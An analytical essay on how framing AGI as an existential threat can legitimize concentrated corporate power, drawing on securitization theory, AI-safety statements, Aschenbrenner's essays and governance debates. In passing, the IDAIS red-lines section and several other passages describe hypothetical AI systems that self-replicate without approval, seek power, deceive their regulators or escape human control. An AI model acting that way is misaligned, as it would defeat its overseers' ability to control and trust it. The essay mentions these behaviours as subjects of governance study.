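# When does framing AGI as an existential threat legitimize concentrated private power?

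## What does it mean to frame something as an existential threat?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some people who build or study advanced AI say it could end human civilization. Private power is concentrated when a few companies or people control a technology, its profits or the rules for it, with little outside check. When does framing AGI as an existential threat legitimize that kind of power? For example, a company might tell a government that the company's own technology could end civilization, then ask for an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.

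In international relations theory, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. These measures break or suspend the usual rules, typically through secrecy, emergency powers or legal immunity. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that they can go too far and can escape the limits that courts and legislatures normally set.

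### The Copenhagen School's account

The theory took shape around 1990 in the work of Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats security as a speech act, meaning an utterance that does something, as a bet or a promise does. On this view, a state official who calls a development a security problem also claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Most earlier writers had treated security as a condition that a country has more or less of, and had assumed that more is better.

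Calling something an existential threat has force because it means that survival is at stake. Wæver describes a security problem as one that could undercut the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". If a state ceases to exist, its tax policy and schools no longer matter, so the danger to the state comes first. The reasoning is even stronger when the claimed threat is human extinction, since no competing interest would outlast humanity.

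Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a fuller scheme in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and the company's request illustrates the steps. A securitizing actor (the company) says that something (AGI that nobody can control) threatens the survival of a referent object (humanity). Scholars call this macrosecuritization when the referent object is larger than a nation. The actor addresses an audience whose acceptance the claim needs, in this case the competition authority and perhaps the legislators who could overrule it. Finally, the actor proposes an extraordinary measure, the waiver. The 1998 book describes the aim as endorsement of "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

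Up to this point the company has only made a securitizing move. The move succeeds if the audience accepts it, and fails if, for example, an official replies that existing law is good enough. Wæver's main example of failure is Central and Eastern Europe, where communist governments had for decades met unwelcome change by declaring it a threat to the state. In 1989 this stopped working. The regimes had long lacked popular legitimacy, but according to Wæver they now also lost support within the ruling elites, and nobody wanted to be the one to call for order.

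The scheme does not settle whether the danger is real. Researchers who use it study whether an audience accepted a claim, and audiences can accept false claims and reject true ones. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a successful securitization means that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive, even if there was no threat to a state's survival. A securitization can also succeed when the threat is grave. The scheme does not show whether the speaker is sincere, either. A company's managers may believe their own warning, be right, and still gain new powers as a result. Whether the danger is real, whether those who warn of it are sincere, and who gains power from the response are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

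### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

A person can warn of a grave danger without asking for emergency powers. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes the direct causes of harm from the conditions that make harm possible. Securitization is a plan to defend something valuable against a threat, while "riskification" is a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (Corry, quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). A threat in this sense usually comes from someone, such as an enemy whom a state can deter or defeat. A risk may have many sources and no clear date, so the natural response is long-term work such as monitoring, keeping safety margins, and making whatever is at risk more resilient. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people treat what is at stake as one good among others and bargain over it.

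Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discuss a requirement that AI developers limit their models' capabilities in biology so that the models do not help anyone make a biological weapon. The same rule could be treated as a response to a threat, as a way to manage a risk, or as ordinary politics. Under a threat-based framing, officials might argue that hostile groups are already looking for such help. An agency would order named companies to restrict their models at once, keep the test results secret and allow no appeal. A risk-based framing treats a danger as something to manage through continuing precaution and regulation. Under this framing, a legislature would create a standing duty for every developer to test each new model, keep its capabilities some way below the level that experts consider dangerous, and report to a regulator that revises the level as evidence comes in. In ordinary politics,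 vaccine researchers would object that the rule slows their work, companies would object to the cost, and legislators might settle on a version that exempts licensed laboratories.

A speaker can call a risk "existential" and still be using a risk-based framing. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, warned in a 2024 statement of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless class the group's statements as risk-based, because the scientists called for research and international governance and did not invoke extraordinary measures.

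The same study shows how much official language can differ within one country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages by theme in twenty-five texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" accounted for 10.67% of codings and "regulation" for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. These counts describe how officials wrote. Finding out whether anyone accepted the framing requires looking at what legislators, agencies and companies did afterwards.

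Framing something as a risk is not always milder than framing it as an existential threat. Corry's article responds to writers who hold that talk of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. These writers have a point, because an emergency can end, while a precaution against something that might happen has no obvious end date. Morsut and Engen classify the lockdowns and mask rules of the COVID-19 pandemic as risk-based measures, which were serious interventions but which people saw as legitimate because the authorities explained them openly. But many governments imposed those lockdowns under emergency powers, so the example doesn't fit clearly into either category. Intrusiveness is a poor guide to which category a measure belongs in, and it is more useful to ask whether the measure stays within published rules that the people it affects can contest.

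### Objections to the theory

The audience is the least developed part of the scheme. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on securitization through repeated ambiguous phrases, points out that the 1998 book describes securitization in two incompatible ways. In some places, it is an act that the speaker performs *in* speaking, which the philosopher J. L. Austin called illocutionary. On this reading, a leader with enough authority securitizes an issue by saying the right words. Elsewhere, the speaker argues that a threat is urgent and a "significant audience" then accepts the argument. Austin called an effect brought about *by* speaking perlocutionary. If securitization works this way, an issue is not securitized until the audience agrees, so the analyst must know whose agreement counts.

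Thierry Balzacq has pressed this objection for many years. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) argue that scholars need to study the utterance, its effects on listeners, and the material and historical conditions that allow it to work. For the company seeking a waiver, this means considering each audience separately. Competition officials can decline to enforce a law, legislators can change it, investors can supply money, and voters can make any of this harder. Voters may believe in the danger and still oppose the waiver.

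Other critics think the Copenhagen School focuses on the wrong things. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, calls the framework too narrow because it concentrates on the speech of dominant actors and the moment when they intervene. Didier Bigo, of the Paris School, goes further and argues that security need not involve survival or urgency. In his view, police forces, border agencies and other security professionals produce it through everyday decisions and technologies, and in doing so confirm their own role as protectors. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, contrasts the Paris School's "logic of routine" with the Copenhagen School's "logic of exception".

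Balzacq and colleagues give the example of governments deploying soldiers at home against terrorism. Governments usually justify this by pointing to an exceptional threat, but the deployment also reorganizes the professions involved and blurs the line between a criminal and an enemy, so things do not simply return to how they were when the threat passes. An AI company could gain lasting influence in a similar way, through security clearances, standard contract terms and regular closed briefings, even if nobody publicly warns of extinction.

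Bourbeau finds both accounts incomplete. A theory of routine does not easily explain sudden change or distinguish security practices from other administrative work. A theory of speeches leaves out the gradual build-up between them. Bourbeau suggests that either can come first. A speech may start the process and routine may then entrench it, or officials may adopt a practice and later justify it in security language. The second sequence matters when studying companies. If a firm kept its research secret for commercial reasons and only later described the secrecy as protection for humanity, the threat framing did not cause the secrecy, although it may have helped preserve it.

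The remaining objection is that the theory was built around states. Wæver wrote that "the concept of security refers to the state", and held that only elites, speaking from within institutions, can invoke it. In a 2009 article discussed on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva, Monika Barthwal-Datta argued that a theory with this starting point cannot account for securitizing moves by others. Bourbeau, drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, argues that a person can speak with authority without being authorized to speak. The head of an AI company holds no public office, but legislators may well defer to them on what AI can do.

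### When a private firm makes the claim

In Wæver's account, the state declares the danger, claims the special right and then exercises it. Wæver regarded abuse as hard to avoid, since those in charge "can easily use it for specific, self-serving purposes". A private firm starts in a weaker position because it cannot suspend a law. A company that wants to coordinate with its rivals needs a public body's permission, so its audience must act on the claim as well as believe it. This makes success easier to observe, since waivers, statutes and contracts leave records. It also weakens accountability, because voters can remove the government that granted the power but not the managers who use it.

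A company can generally keep its research secret or raise a very large sum from investors without breaking any rule. Under a strict reading of the theory, neither would count as securitization. Warning of an existential threat can still have an effect if it leads critics to tolerate secrecy they would otherwise have fought, or investors to accept unusual terms. That effect is harder to demonstrate than a change in the law, so claims about it need better evidence.

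Firms can also shape what their audience knows about the danger. The closest precedent is the private security industry. According to Euro Prospects' summary of work by the political scientist Anna Leander, private military and security companies gather and analyze much of the intelligence behind security assessments, and they have products to sell. Such companies can influence their audience without fear-mongering. Leander's *Marketing Security Matters* examines the sober website of Control Risks, a respected commercial security firm, and argues that such marketing entrenches existing securitizations and leaves citizens less room to reclaim an issue for politics.

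An official who must judge an AI company's warning has a similar problem, because the company that trained a model holds much of the evidence about its abilities. But unlike a security consultancy, which mostly advises on dangers that other people create, an AI developer that warns about AGI may be building it.

Firms with security roles may not have sought them. Bures and Carrapico's *Private security beyond private military and security companies* observes that new legal and technical regulations by public authorities oblige many ordinary businesses to perform security functions. Sliwinski's *From Securitization to Securitism* (2026) takes a darker view, naming big companies, including technology companies, as the most prominent non-state actors "driving and benefiting from" the trend. But a company's gain does not prove that its warning caused the securitization, since a firm may profit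 from one that generals or ministers began. A firm may also campaign for emergency rules and end up worse off under them.

### Legitimation, legitimacy and forms of private power

The verb "legitimize" covers both legitimation, which happens when people accept a measure as rightful, and legitimacy, which means the measure is in fact rightful. Researchers can find out from votes, rulings and surveys whether officials and the public accepted the waiver, but whether they ought to have accepted it is a moral question. They might approve a waiver that does little except protect established companies from competition, or refuse one that would have prevented a disaster.

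Wæver's theory has no standard for judging whether a securitization is morally right. Wæver rejects the idea that an observer can define people's true security interests independently of what elites declare, and thinks all attempts to do so have failed. Anyone who wants to say that a securitization was wrong therefore needs a standard from elsewhere. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* gives one such test, which is that securitization should look in advance like the best option when compared with less harmful ones.

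A company can gain power over information, capital or rules. Control of information means deciding what outsiders may learn about a technology, including how it performed in tests and where it failed. Control of capital means holding the money, computer chips and data centers that others need to compete. Control of rules means writing the law, shaping how officials apply it, or escaping it. At its worst, control of rules becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain.

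These forms often reinforce one another, but one can grow while another shrinks. A strict licensing rule might cost a large developer a lot of money and still strengthen its position, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Outside checks matter in each case. A company that must open its records to an independent inspector still holds a lot of information, but it no longer decides alone who sees it.

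### Recognizing a successful securitization

Five questions help to tell a successful securitization from a warning that changed nothing, and to identify who gained from it:

1. Who says that something threatens survival, and whose survival do they mean?
2. What measure do they want, and which usual rule would it break or suspend? If it would break none, the request may belong to risk regulation or ordinary politics.
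3. Which audience had the power to grant the measure, and did it do so? A vote, a waiver or a signed contract is evidence of acceptance; an expression of concern is not.
4. Would the audience have granted the same thing without the claim about survival, for instance to help industry or to keep ahead of a rival state?
5. Who controlled the information, capital or rules afterwards, and who could inspect, limit or withdraw that control?

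## Who frames AGI as an existential threat, and who accepts the claim?

People who warn about AGI usually make one of two claims. One is that AGI threatens humanity, because its makers may lose control of it or someone may use it for mass killing. The other is that a rival country threatens the nation if it gets AGI first. Many speakers believe both, but the dangers have different sources. If China gave up AI research, Americans would have much less to fear from Chinese AGI, but an American company could still lose control of its own system. Making AGI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of a runaway system, but a rival who owned an obedient one would still be dangerous.

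The two fears also lead to different policies. People who fear the technology have reason to restrain every company that builds it, at home and abroad, while those who fear a rival have reason to speed up domestic companies, protect their secrets, or bring them under government direction.

### The threat to humanity

The best-known version of the claim that AI threatens humanity is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Several professors at Chinese institutions also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

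The sentence doesn't mention an adversary or a specific measure. The center wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but did not propose a particular law or power.

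Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless class the statement as threat-based, because the signers spoke of extinction and drew a comparison with nuclear war, which governments have long treated as exceptional. This classification seems too strong, because the signers asked for no extraordinary measure. A person could sign the statement while favoring anything from a larger research budget to a worldwide ban. The vagueness probably helped bring together signers who compete with one another or disagree about policy.

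Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading researchers from China and the West, have been much more specific. Their Beijing statement, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things. The scientists wanted governments to start registering the most powerful models immediately, and developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would stay within the lines.

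Six months later in Venice, in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the group asked states to keep cooperation on safety "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Developers of models above a set capability level would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince scientists that a system is safe. Independent auditors would check it. Above certain warning thresholds, governments could require experts to approve the safety case before training continued.

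Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based, but in the same article they judge that governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could set up a system to register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability. The Beijing proposal comes close to such a system. Whether it counts as ordinary regulation depends on details the scientists left open, such as whether a company could appeal when a regulator blocked its model.

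The group's latest statement starts with a more immediate danger. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states now have. The signers called this a "common threat" and said that biological misuse would soon follow. A government can accept that argument out of national interest alone, because such attacks would endanger its own power stations and hospitals.

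### The threat from a rival

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays by a former OpenAI employee, gives the fullest version of the claim about a rival. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was strikingly plausible by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, which would produce superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

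In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the military effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let its owner find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. He thinks China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies. He therefore concludes that "the United States must win."

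Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger to humanity, and in the closing essay, *Parting Thoughts*, includes losing control of the technology among the "very real safety risks". Aschenbrenner argues that winning comes first because only a comfortable lead leaves time for caution. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, but would not dare to with a lead of two months. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that understood the danger would also understand the prize, and would expect the other side to break the agreement and race ahead.

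The policies Aschenbrenner draws from the forecast are close to the opposite of what the IDAIS scientists wanted. Aschenbrenner rejects a pause, wants companies to build their data centers in the United States and tighten security around their research, and expects the government to take over the final stage. This position gives companies that already lead a strong argument for public help, though it would not necessarily favor private companies, since Aschenbrenner thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the forecast. When the essays came out, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

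### How American institutions describe the danger

Both claims appear in the twenty-five American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded. The press articles came mainly from CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers used thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

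"Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. These counts fit the idea that one vocabulary is about rules and another is about enemies, but the two overlap, since "militarization" also appeared with "risk" 27 times.

Government bodies differed sharply in how much they wrote about military matters. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote far more about them in its 2019 report than President Biden did in the 2023 executive order, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, wrote even more in a 2020 report. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of that report's codings, about four times the commission's share. Most of the technical groups instead described a danger to humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner and Project 2025, a policy agenda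 from conservative organizations, were exceptions. Two of the twenty-five texts used no security framing.

The figures cannot show how the American government as a whole thinks, because the researchers chose texts that discussed AI together with security, risk or emerging threats. They also report no test of whether two people coding separately would have agreed. A count reflects a document's subject as well as its author's attitude. The Congressional Research Service report was about AI and national security, so it would have mentioned the military often even if its author had thought the danger exaggerated.

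The contrast between the executive order and the commission's report is also hard to explain because the two documents came from different kinds of institution, under different presidents, four years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, which is plausible. They also consider the party in power, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. They call this inconclusive because a 2020 order by Trump mostly used the language of risk. Twenty-five texts are too few to separate these explanations.

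### Why national rivalry tends to win

In his 2023 University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Alexander Sears concluded that claims of a threat to the nation have usually prevailed over claims of a threat to all humanity. He examined ten attempts to make governments treat something as a threat to all humanity, including campaigns over atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone layer and global warming. No world government can act for humanity, so success depends on agreement among the great powers. Sears found that the attempts failed when those powers put their own security and standing first.

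The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows how this happens. It would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave up theirs. Each side could describe the other as the danger, and both went on to build large arsenals. Buzan and Wæver's general explanation, in a 2009 article, is that having a clear outsider to define itself against strengthens loyalty within a nation, and humanity has no such outsider.

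Sears's argument describes a tendency, since the campaigns over the ozone layer, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons all succeeded at least in part. The cases also differ in more than rivalry. Protecting the ozone layer, for example, did not require any state to give up a weapon. Sears also defines failure partly by outcome, as a warning that does not lead states to reduce the danger enough. This definition leaves little room for a government that thinks only of its own nation and still removes a danger to everyone.

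*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) uses Sears's findings to criticize *Situational Awareness*. Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly meant the danger of AGI to the human species. Deogin's main objection is that the essays could help cause the race they describe. If American officials decide that they must have superintelligence first, Chinese officials have good reason to decide the same, and each side will then see the other's preparations as proof that its own decision was right.

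Deogin also doubts that the winner would use its lead to improve safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program that had prompted it failed. Officials who have told the public that national survival depends on speed will find it hard to explain a six-month delay. A country might also attack a rival to stop it from building a superintelligence that could disable the country's nuclear forces. And if national security agencies make the decisions in secret, Deogin expects the AI companies to gain power and become harder for outsiders to hold to account.

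These are serious objections, especially the one about the lead, because Aschenbrenner's case for safety depends on that lead. But Deogin does not show that a lasting moratorium would work. Each side would need to see what the other was doing, and Deogin mostly assumes that surveillance could be good enough. Aschenbrenner's worry that one side would cheat remains real. It is also hard to tell how much any essay contributes to a race between two governments that already distrusted each other.

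### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's argument but do not think that national security always works against humanity. For example, the American government might make AI companies protect their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, to stop its rival China from copying them. That would also keep the models away from terrorists. The United States ended its biological weapons program partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and this made the world safer. States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only after some had given up their programs for their own reasons.

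On this view, the danger a government has in mind and its response to that danger matter most. A state that fears engineered diseases or uncontrollable AI will tend to adopt safeguards that also help other countries, while one that mainly fears coming second in AI will tend to build faster, take more risks and turn the technology to military use. Officials would justify both policies as national security, but the same company might face strict safety tests under the first and receive cheap land and electricity under the second.

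### Belief and consent

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly early signers, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. They signed mainly because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample was small and self-selected, but it suggests that signing such a letter does not necessarily mean supporting the proposed policy or expecting a catastrophe.

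In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, a comparison of surveys that Our World in Data published in November. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. The polls show that the public would be receptive to a warning about AGI, but neither question asked about a specific policy, so they don't show what people would accept in response. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want strict rules for companies and strongly oppose letting them coordinate in private. The answer may also reflect worries about jobs or schools rather than survival.

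Employees of AI companies have come closer to endorsing a measure. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, signed by more than 1,100 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The proposal reflects fear of the technology more than fear of a rival, since it depends on cooperation between countries. The request is limited, because the signers can support developing these tools without agreeing to slow down, and they may disagree about when anyone should use the tools or who should decide. Employees also cannot grant their employers any legal power, although a company may find it hard to do without their support.

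President Trump can grant such power, or at least ask Congress for it, but has sent mixed signals. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

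This is some movement toward accepting that AI is dangerous, but not consent to extraordinary measures, and the last remark rules out even fairly ordinary ones. Trump will consider protecting people from the technology as long as the country keeps its lead over China, a condition one would expect from Sears's argument.

American officials often describe AI as a contest with China, but even this view has not so far led them to adopt the emergency program that Aschenbrenner expected. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. But Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of the political steps predicted in *Situational Awareness* had not happened or had been reversed. Companies had not merged their efforts, Congress had not supplied trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened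 export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this could change.

In a 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a phrase quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on AI risk. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech notes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI, but its contributors are unsure whether Chinese leaders mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. The American and Chinese governments could therefore both endorse "control" of AI while disagreeing about what they are trying to prevent.

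## How could a warning about AGI give its author more power?

Once officials accept that AI needs controlling, someone has to decide how, and the companies that build the most capable models are well placed to help. Critics of the industry describe four ways a warning about AGI could strengthen the company that gives it. Insiders may come to seem like the only experts, costly rules may drive out small competitors, the danger may become a reason to build the technology first, and present harms may get less attention. Each depends on a different audience and would leave different evidence.

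### Deferring to insiders

Suppose the head of an AI company tells a legislative committee that the company's next model might escape human control. The legislators cannot check this themselves, so they ask the company's staff to explain the danger. The staff then help define which models are dangerous and how to test for the danger. The company has now shaped the rules for its own product, although nobody voted to give it that role.

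For the warning to give its author power, legislators and regulators must believe it, as must the journalists who choose which experts to quote. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, sum up the message that critics hear in testimony giving this warning: "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". The AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the industry, thinks deference to AGI's builders extends well beyond AI. If AGI is about to transform medicine, its builders start to look like experts on hospitals, and nurses lose their say in how their own work changes.

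An executive's appearance at a hearing is weak evidence that warning about AGI gave the company more power. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually while playing down the dangers of their products. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator cited the danger as its reason for preferring a company's account to that of independent scientists, or if a definition from a company memo became law. A warning can also be a reason to involve outsiders. The IDAIS scientists, who take the danger very seriously, want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims.

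### Rules that only large firms can afford

A warning may persuade legislators to pass an expensive safety rule. If complying costs about the same for every company, a large one can pay, while smaller ones close, sell or never start. The company that gave the warning then has fewer competitors. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms of using extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

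As a hypothetical example, suppose testing, security and outside audits cost every AI developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for one with $100 million. The larger company would still pay the $50 million, so it would gain financially only if weaker competition added more than that to its annual profits.

Legislators can change the result by exempting some firms based on revenue or compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The table gives the yearly cost as a share of revenue for four imaginary companies. Only the large developer and the last startup train models above the compute threshold.

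| Who must comply | Large developer ($10 billion revenue) | Mid-sized firm ($510 million) | Startup with small models ($100 million) | Startup with a very large model ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 0.5% | 9.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Firms with revenue above $500 million | 0.5% | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Firms training above the compute threshold | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The revenue threshold protects both startups, but the mid-sized firm's bill jumped from nothing to $50 million when its revenue passed $500 million. A firm just below the threshold has a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a company that already pays. Phasing in the cost would weaken that incentive.

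The compute threshold exempts most small firms, but it still covers a startup that is trying to challenge the leaders. That startup has probably raised far more from investors than it earns, so a cost equal to 50% of its revenue may be less of a burden than it sounds. If the threshold stays fixed, it will cover more firms as chips get cheaper, and better training methods may allow dangerous models to fall below it.

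This assumes that the cost is the same for every company. If the cost rises with the number and power of the models a company trains, a large developer pays more and its advantage shrinks. A government could also run the tests itself and charge each company in proportion to its revenue.

Exempting small firms reduces safety, because a small firm can build a dangerous model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as disruptive, and he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies.

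To show that a warning produced such a barrier, one would need to find small firms that left the market or failed to enter it because of the rule, and legislators who voted for the rule because of the danger described in the warning. If large firms lobbied against exemptions for small ones, that would suggest the barrier was part of their aim.

Regulatory capture can set in after a good law has passed. The agency depends mainly on the companies it regulates for technical information and trained staff. Those companies follow its every decision, while each member of the public has little at stake in any one of them. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline. But a high compliance cost does not amount to capture. Rules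 on testing new drugs also weigh most heavily on small companies, and few people would abolish the rules for that reason.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for one day a week. A politician could give the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups, which did not need to cooperate or even meet.

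In AI, the Baptists would be researchers who fear for humanity, and the bootlegger would be a large developer that wants fewer rivals. Bristow and colleagues warn that academics and charities can unintentionally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk. But AI fits the model imperfectly, because one company can play both parts. Its chief executive may fear extinction while its finance staff notice that a licensing rule would keep competitors out.

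Baptists and bootleggers want the same law but would write its details differently, since Baptists would also like the police to arrest bootleggers. Researchers who fear AGI have reason to want limits that bind the largest developers most, because those companies train the most capable models. A developer looking for protection from competition would prefer limits that restrict newcomers but not its own next model. One test of a proposed rule is therefore whether it would let inspectors enter the company that proposed it and give someone the power to stop that company's training.

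Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower AI development. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training, and to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. The access requirement would bind Anthropic itself, which a company that wanted regulation only for its own profit would avoid, but Legum notes that it was unclear how the requirement would work in practice. Much would depend on whether evaluators could publish what they found.

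### Building it first

Some people who think AGI is dangerous conclude that they should build it. They reason that someone will build it anyway, so careful people need to do it before careless or hostile people do. For that they need money, chips and freedom from rules that would slow them down. The main audiences for this argument are investors, talented employees who might otherwise refuse to take part, and officials who could stop the project.

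In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan calls executives who argue this way "reluctant guardians". Each company can point to a competitor that might be less careful, so "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". The argument resembles Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead, but with a company in the lead instead of a country.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long written about AI risk, defends one version, which he calls "plan C". Safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race. He reduces both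 plans to the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate.

A company that held back its strongest model for safety work would behave differently from one that released it at once. But outsiders would have to trust the company to hold the model back, and by then the company would have the most powerful technology in the world. The argument for racing also depends on rivals being close behind, and a company that races may bring them closer by showing what is possible and frightening them into spending more.

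Evidence for this mechanism would include investors or officials giving a company resources because they thought it was the safest builder. How the company used any lead would show whether that reasoning was sound. If it released each model as soon as it could, it did not use its lead to reduce the danger it had cited to justify that lead.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

News coverage and legislators' time are limited. If a warning about extinction takes up enough of both, a company may escape rules on discrimination, surveillance or working conditions that would cost it money now. O’Sullivan gives the example of Amazon warehouse workers, whose handheld devices direct their movements and monitor their breaks. Debating whether AGI will abolish all work would not change those conditions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on AGI as a "sociotechnical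 fiction", borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems.

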